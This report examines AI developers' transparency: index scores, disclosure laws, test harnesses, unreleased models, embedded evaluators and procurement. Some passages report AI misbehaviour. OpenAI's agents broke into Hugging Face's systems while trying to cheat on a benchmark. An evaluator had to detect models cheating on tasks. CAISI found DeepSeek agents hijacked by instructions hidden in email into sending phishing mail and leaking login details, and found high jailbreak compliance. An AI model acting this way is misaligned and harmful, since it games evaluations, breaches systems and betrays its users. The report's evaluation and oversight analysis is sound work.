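Nine companies appear in both editions of the index. Their average fell from 55 to 49, so lower scores at the same companies explain only about six points of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The other 11 points come from the change in companies, because the five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower, four of them by nine points or more, while IBM and Writer rose sharply. Without IBM and Writer, the average for this group fell from 54 to 39.

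Changes to the indicators are harder to adjust for. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were made by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. The researchers also raised the standard for earning a point. A developer used to get a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last stage of development. A developer that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

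Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2025, reports written by companies scored an average of 54, while those written by researchers averaged 25. This is partly because companies can disclose things that outsiders couldn't find, and partly because the companies that declined to write a report may be less forthcoming anyway. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on public information, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. The gap is much smaller on these indicators, which suggests that writing its own report raises a company's score considerably.

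The fall in Mistral's transparency score from 55 to 18 is weak evidence that it became more secretive about comparable products. The 2024 score was for the open-weight Mistral 7B and the 2025 score was for the closed-weight Mistral Medium 3, and Mistral wrote only the 2024 report. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is stronger evidence because Meta wrote both reports and both models had open weights, although the new questions also affected its score.

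The most direct evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. These examples don't show how common the practice is, but changes in scoring cannot explain them.

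Much of the earlier rise from 37 to 58 came about because researchers asked companies for information. The questions were the same in both years, but in 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to report it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during that process. This information became public, so the gain was real. The following year, the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30%.

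The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Most large developers probably became less transparent between 2024 and 2025, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The scores do not show that they were less transparent in 2025 than in 2023.

### American, Chinese and European developers

The nine American companies averaged 43 in 2025, and the four from elsewhere averaged 35.5. Without IBM, the American average is 36.5. Mistral, the only company from the European Union, scored 18. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 29. Their five most direct American competitors (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) averaged 33, only four points more.

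Developers in different countries differ more in what they disclose than in how much. The table shows the share of indicators that each of five flagship models satisfied.

| Subject | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition of training data | 17% | 17% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Computing power | 44% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Model's design | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
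| Risks | 20% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Usage data | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

DeepSeek and Alibaba mostly disclose how they built their models. DeepSeek ranked third for transparency about computing power, after IBM and Writer, because it disclosed its hardware, who provided it, how long training took and how it divided its computing power between teams. Neither Chinese company earned a point for usage data or for monitoring after release. Anthropic and OpenAI publish risk tests and rules for use but disclose little about their models' design.

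Companies from the same country also tend to disclose the same things. DeepSeek and Alibaba received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI on 85.

Some of the difference between countries may come from the method. All the researchers work in the United States. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searches on the two Chinese companies, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may assume American or Western practices. A Chinese developer might coordinate closely with its government through channels that earn no points. Two companies are also a small sample. The researchers approached three other Chinese developers, but Baidu and 01.AI declined, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did not reply.

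### Reasons to disclose and reasons to withhold

Disclosure lets outsiders check a company's claims and hold it responsible for its actions. For example, authors can find out whether a developer used their books, and researchers can judge whether a test result is meaningful. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the benchmarks it reports, so outsiders cannot use these disclosures to confirm or rule out suspected contamination in either Chinese or American models.

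Companies have less reason to publish facts that could be used against them. Twelve of the 13 companies published pre-release capability results, which help sell a model, but only four published pre-release risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Copyright cases also discourage openness about training data, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one.

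Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that it was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons. It said that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in the data, and that a competitor could work out Google's methods by combining figures for computing power with the number of parameters and a summary of the data. For environmental figures, it cited the lack of a standard way to report them.

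The argument that disclosure helps competitors is strongest for training methods and model design. Published methods help followers catch up, so an American developer that disclosed everything IBM discloses would probably shorten the American lead. The argument is much weaker for risk tests, misuse reports or the number of users, because competitors would learn little from them about how to build a model. Even disclosing computing power may give competitors only modest extra help, because Epoch AI already publishes outside estimates for many models.

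Security is a better reason for withholding some details than for withholding everything. Wan and colleagues argue that a company can describe how it protects its weights from theft with little or no loss of security, and note that Anthropic and Google both did so. They also cite IBM's score as evidence that a company can be highly transparent if it chooses to be. But IBM has less to lose than the frontier developers. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so its disclosures don't help competitors build a frontier model. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most. Wan and colleagues leave open the question of when transparency conflicts with other values.

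Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection soon after the first edition appeared. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, written for the research group EleutherAI, they argued that the index overemphasised things "easy for companies to address on paper without making real change". They also accused it of factual errors and of bias against openly released models. They rescored BLOOMZ, an open model, at 85%, while the highest score in that edition was 54%. EleutherAI develops open models itself, so it has an interest in how the index treats them.

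The 2025 scores partly support the complaint about paperwork. Every company got the points for publishing terms of use and a list of changes to its model. Companies earned 69% of the points for rules on acceptable use but only 15% of those for the properties of their training data. But paperwork alone doesn't earn a high score, since xAI and Midjourney also had terms of use and each scored 14.

Wan and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, so they made some questions stricter. For instance, a company that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests now has to publish the code and prompts. They defend the index as a way to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) already gave this as an aim. These two purposes can conflict, because a company that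 learns to write better reports may gain points faster than the public gains useful information.

The researchers disclose their connections to the companies and rules they study. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

### What the law requires

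Several laws now require developers to disclose information, but much of it goes only to officials.

| Law | What developers must publish | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (August 2025) | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for models with "systemic risk" |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (January 2026) | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
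| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| China's interim measures for generative AI (August 2023) | The model's name and registration number, for registered services | A security assessment; details of the training data on request |

The EU requires a training data summary for both closed and open models. Developers must use an official template to list their main sources of data, including the websites from which they took the most material. The technical documentation is more detailed and covers the model's architecture, the computing power used to train it and its energy consumption, but the public has no right to see it. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents.

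Open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that many and Kimi K2.5 only about half. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI. A rule based on computing power can therefore miss a strong model that a developer behind the frontier trains with less computation, although the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

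The EU's code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply with the law. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model. They must publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing their technical documentation but doesn't require it. By the time of the 2025 index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full and xAI in part. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed, but they must still obey the law if they offer their models in the EU.

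Signatories scored 11 points higher than the other companies in the index, but the code can't explain much of that difference because it appeared midway through the scoring. Wan and colleagues expected the mandatory training data summary to have a larger effect on future scores. The EU could impose fines only from August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

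California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must separately publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain in general terms what they left out and why. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the public cannot obtain those reports through a records request.

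New York's law follows California's closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish an annual report. Neither state requires developers to publish how much computing power or energy they used.

China requires services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before they open to the public. The internet regulator publishes lists of registered services, and apps must show which registered model they use. The authorities do not publish the assessments, and they can also require providers to explain where the training data came from, how much there was and how it was labelled. These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research or internal use. DeepSeek and Alibaba may therefore have given Chinese officials substantial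 information about their models that an index of public disclosure does not count.

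## What outsiders cannot assess when disclosure is limited

Outsiders comparing American and Chinese models don't know how much computation went into training, what software surrounded a model in a test, whether the model behind a product's name has changed, or how capable the unreleased models are. Only the developers have this information.

### Training computation

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, so in 95 days those chips could have done at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips never run at full speed in training, and Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations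 implies that they ran at about a third of full speed. At half speed, the total would have been 3.2 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI gives no estimate for most leading closed models, including o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and writes "Unknown" instead. It labels its other estimates by reliability. According to its *Data on AI Models*, a "Confident" estimate is accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. The last column of the table applies those factors.

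| Model | ECI | Estimated operations | Label | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 139.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 138.7 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
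| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | None | Unknown | – |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as R1, according to the central estimates, but the ranges are so wide that the true ratio could be anywhere from a fifth to 1,500. An outsider therefore cannot tell how efficiently OpenAI trained it. The same problem affects the earlier comparison with Kimi K2.5, which appeared to need an eleventh of GPT-5's computation.

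Despite the uncertainty, the estimates indicate that R1 used much less computation than Grok 3, which came out within a month of it and scored about the same. Even the lowest estimate for Grok 3 is almost three times the highest for R1. But this doesn't show that Chinese developers in general are more efficient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also matched R1's score with about the same computation, although OpenAI released it more than six months later and could use newer methods.

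The ranges also matter for laws with a computing threshold. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations falls inside the ranges for both R1 and GPT-5. R1 is probably below it and GPT-5 probably above, but we can't be sure of either from Epoch's figures. Grok 3 is above the EU's threshold anywhere in its range, but could be on either side of California's, which is 10²⁶. The EU's rule can work without public figures because developers know their own totals and the EU can demand documents. But journalists and customers can't check a developer's claim that its model falls below the threshold.

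### Test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference came from the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on earlier work.

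| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard score. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

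ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a score from one shouldn't be compared with a score from the other. Press reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web admits making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%. OpenAI led its launch announcement for Astra with the 99.9%, although it already knew how much the harness mattered, having published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol, in July.

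A harness can even change which model seems better. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, about twice the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5 in its own harness. The claim advertises the vendor's product, so it deserves some scepticism. If it is right, though, the two models are level when each has a harness that suits it. Readers who don't know which harness was used can't tell how much of a score is due to the model.

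Evaluators also have to decide which successes count. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. An evaluator can look for signs of cheating in the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI gave to METR but does not give to ordinary users.

### Changes under one name

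Epoch lists two versions of GPT-4, which score 125.8 (March 2023) and 121.7 (June 2023) on the ECI. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 144.0 in March 2025 to 142.6 in May and 146.2 in June. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the models may have changed less than their scores did. But if a study names only "GPT-4" or "Gemini 2.5 Pro", readers can't tell which version it tested, and the scores differ by up to four points, or about three months of progress at the recent pace. Versions are also easy to mix up, and Epoch's own table gives the May version of Gemini the June version's display name.

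OpenAI and Google put dates on these versions, so the changes were not secret. If a developer changed a model without a new version number, outsiders could find out only by repeating a test and getting a different result, and small tests often miss such changes. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly one month, its score on 100 new questions of the same difficulty the next month would have to fall below about 69 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A developer could therefore make a model noticeably worse for some users without a test this small revealing it.

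A service can also pass requests to a different model, either openly, as with Fable's blocked requests, or secretly, as Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing. Anyone who runs open weights avoids this problem because a downloaded file stays the same, and two researchers can confirm that they tested identical copies.

### Models that the public cannot use

Public rankings compare released products, so a lag based on release dates is the time between two launches. It equals the lag in development only if both developers wait equally long before releasing their models.

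Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model on 1 December that matches one an American developer released on 1 May. The public lag is seven months. If the American developer had its model five months before release, it had it on 1 December of the previous year. If the Chinese developer had its model one month before release, it had it on 1 November, 11 months later. As a formula:

lag between laboratories = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

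With the delays reversed, the lag would be three months. With equal delays, it would stay at seven.

The best evidence on release delays at American developers comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had finished in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR published its findings on 5 November, so Anthropic had held the oldest model for at least three months. Three months may not be its normal delay, because some internal models may be experiments that it never intends to sell. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it. The example's one-month delay for the Chinese developer is an assumption.

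Unreleased models can also change the apparent speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. However, METR's estimate depends on its choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods and is 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models.

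The faster AI capabilities improve, the larger the gap between unreleased models and the public frontier for the same release delay. At 14 ECI points a year, a model five months from release is about 6 points ahead of the public frontier, and at twice that pace it is about 12 points ahead.

Several developers restricted access to their strongest systems in 2026. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, so public tests of Fable can understate what approved users can do with Mythos in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, and Google limited Gemini 4 Argon. In June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A model released in stages has more than one release date, so the measured lag between countries depends on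 which date an analyst uses.

Companies' public statements do not always give outsiders the information they lack. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. A private version of the same report put the central estimate just under 2 and added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read both versions and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public wording was probably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression.

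### Testing by government institutes

Agreements with government institutes give outsiders some evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities before its release. Institutes were already doing this testing by December 2026, including on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and they can test models without the safeguards included in customers' versions.

The public learns only what the institute publishes, and Khanna's letter about CAISI shows why that is a concern. Testing just before release also comes too late for some problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive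 their developers, adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models as well as on the models themselves. Apollo sells its services as an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can examine unreleased models, internal records and staff accounts. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

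Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

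OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table combines terms from CNA and Transluce with those Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
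| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
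| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of internal alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot tell the public how good it is. This restriction matters most for measuring the gap between countries' leading models. The staff will give their complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

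Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on talking to OpenAI staff. She told NPR that nobody has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

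Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk.

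METR's study of Anthropic, which began before the new programme and is separate from it, is the best test so far of what deep access achieves. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and use of AI. They concluded with confidence that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, an explanation that outsiders could not rule out.

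Readers cannot check that conclusion properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to trust METR that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. The argument has some force, but it lets Anthropic decide which evidence about itself the public may see.

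Evaluators who are given access can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

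Most of this work had only just begun in December. Transluce's six weeks of work started that month, and Apollo's pilot, which OpenAI announced in mid-November, will last four months. Both developers are American, so even a full account of their unreleased models would supply only one of the two delays needed to calculate the lag between American and Chinese laboratories.

### Audits and labelled test conditions

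Auditors check a company's statements against its records, using agreed rules. They could confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations, or that customers received the version they had paid for, without publishing anything about the model's design. Leading American developers promised in September's White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Auditors also lack agreed rules. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledges that questions of access, reporting and funding remain open. Evaluators have started to write their own standards. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can at least see what limits it worked under.

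Labelling test conditions is much easier, because it requires no access to a company's offices. ARC Prize has promised to report and label results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, and it publishes its testing code and policy. Readers can then see whether two scores are comparable. The labels clear up the confusion over Astra, but only on ARC Prize's own benchmarks. Even there, ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter passes from one request to the next.

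## Buying AI systems with incomplete information

Companies and public bodies that buy AI systems lack most of the facts that outside evaluators also lack, but they can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier answers their questions. The table lists what buyers need to know.

| Fact | What the buyer can find out itself | What only the supplier can tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | The seller's name and whatever the seller publishes | Which base model the developer started from |
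| Performance on the buyer's tasks | Most of it, through a trial | Whether customers get the version in the trial |
| Data handling | What the contract promises | Who can read the data, and what goes into training |
| Version changes | Large ones, by repeating the trial | Small ones, and when they happened |
| Security | Resistance to known attacks | Past incidents and known weaknesses |
| Total cost | Cost per finished task | Future prices and retirement dates |

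The supplier may not have the answers either. Often one company develops the model, another hosts it and a third builds the product, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out. The buyer may have a contract with only one of them.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

Few buyers can run serious security tests, but a government institute can run them once for everybody. CAISI did this for DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights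 itself instead of using the company's service. The results therefore apply to buyers who host the models themselves, and don't cover how DeepSeek's service handles data.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested two kinds of attack:

- In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.
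- In *jailbreaking*, the user words a forbidden request so that the model will comply. With a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.

Hijacking matters most for a company whose agent reads email from strangers, while jailbreaking matters more for a chatbot that anyone can use. NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a buyer might accept a 12% risk but not a 60% one.

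CAISI tested for censorship with 190 questions, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That would rule them out for a school buying a history tutor, but it matters much less to a firm sorting invoices. CAISI later enlarged the question set, so NIST warns against comparing these scores with Kimi K2 Thinking's.

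The cost finding was the most surprising, because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. But a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, since a model that charges half as much per token as another but needs three times as many tokens costs 50% more per task. CAISI compared models that performed at a similar level and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 across 13 benchmarks. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that this was a smaller model. Comparing by performance is still right for a buyer who cares about results, though the 35% figure doesn't apply to a buyer who already owns the hardware. The figure also became outdated quickly, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was mostly cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini by spring 2026.

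CAISI's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation covered only one foreign company, so it can't support a claim about foreign AI in general. The censorship test looked for only one government's narratives. The jailbreaking comparison may also have been uneven, because a company that hosts a model can add filters that the weights alone don't include. A buyer who hosts DeepSeek's model could add filters too.

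DeepSeek has since replaced all three models, so the 94% may not apply to its current ones. CAISI has tested newer Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It completed that assessment 22 days after the model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. Buyers who need to decide sooner have to do their own testing.

### Composer 2 and its unannounced base model

CAISI at least knew which models it was testing, which users of AI products do not always know. In March 2026 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that the base model accounted for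 only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation that confirmed the origin. They examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Cursor's developer, Anysphere. The investigators requested documents, written answers and briefings, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also found that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash had deployed several families of Chinese models. They did not establish that the companies' use of these models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

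A buyer who had to exclude Chinese models couldn't have told from Composer 2's name or interface that it was built on one. The blogger cozypet points out in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that K2.5's licence requires some products to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently, and Cursor's interface didn't. But customers can't rely on such a term, because the licence is between Cursor and Moonshot.

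Testing the model's coding would not have helped either, because a good score doesn't show where a model came from. Its successor, Composer 2.5, has the same Chinese base and rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A developer did find the evidence by inspecting Cursor's API, but a supplier can easily rename a model. The buyer's best option was to ask Cursor in writing, though by 23 March a web search would have been enough.

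*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo, lets American agencies ask a vendor about any training or development outside the United States, including the type of activity and the country. An honest answer about Composer 2 would have mentioned China, but agencies don't have to ask. They must request a model, system or data card, though the memo does not require the card to name the base model.

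Robinson's figure of a quarter also shows how hard it is to define a Chinese model. An early draft of a federal contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Composer 2 could pass or fail that test, depending on whether its base model counts. A buyer with a strict rule should therefore ask about every model the product was built from.

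The model behind a product can also change after the purchase. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If it did, customers who had tested Cursor's Composer would be using a different model from the one they approved.

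### What procurement rules require

General disclosure laws give buyers some information, and procurement rules can add more.

| Rule or guidance | Where it applies | What the supplier discloses |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memo M-26-04 (December 2025) | Federal purchases of language models, except for national security systems | Acceptable use policy; model, system or data card; user guides; a channel for feedback. Foreign training only if the agency asks |
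| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause (October 2026) | GSA contracts for language models that handle government data | Changes made for foreign governments; model replacements; worse performance; security incidents |
| US order on DeepSeek (July 2026) | Federal civilian agencies | No separate duty; agencies must exclude and remove the products |
| EU model contract clauses for AI (2025) | Public buyers that choose to use them | For high-risk systems, technical documentation, instructions for use and evidence for audits |
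| UK procurement policy note 017 (2025) | Central government, with optional questions | Use of AI in writing the bid or delivering the service |
| China's rules for generative AI (2023) | Services open to the public in mainland China | Name and registration number of the registered model |

The American memo, issued by Vought, implements an executive order against ideological bias, so its questions are mostly about bias, and any extra ones should be "directly relevant" to that. It advises agencies not to demand sensitive details such as weights. DOE (2026) has made the memo's requirements mandatory across the Department of Energy. However, the memo exempts models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence. Agencies should still check these models before using them, but they may have no vendor to ask.

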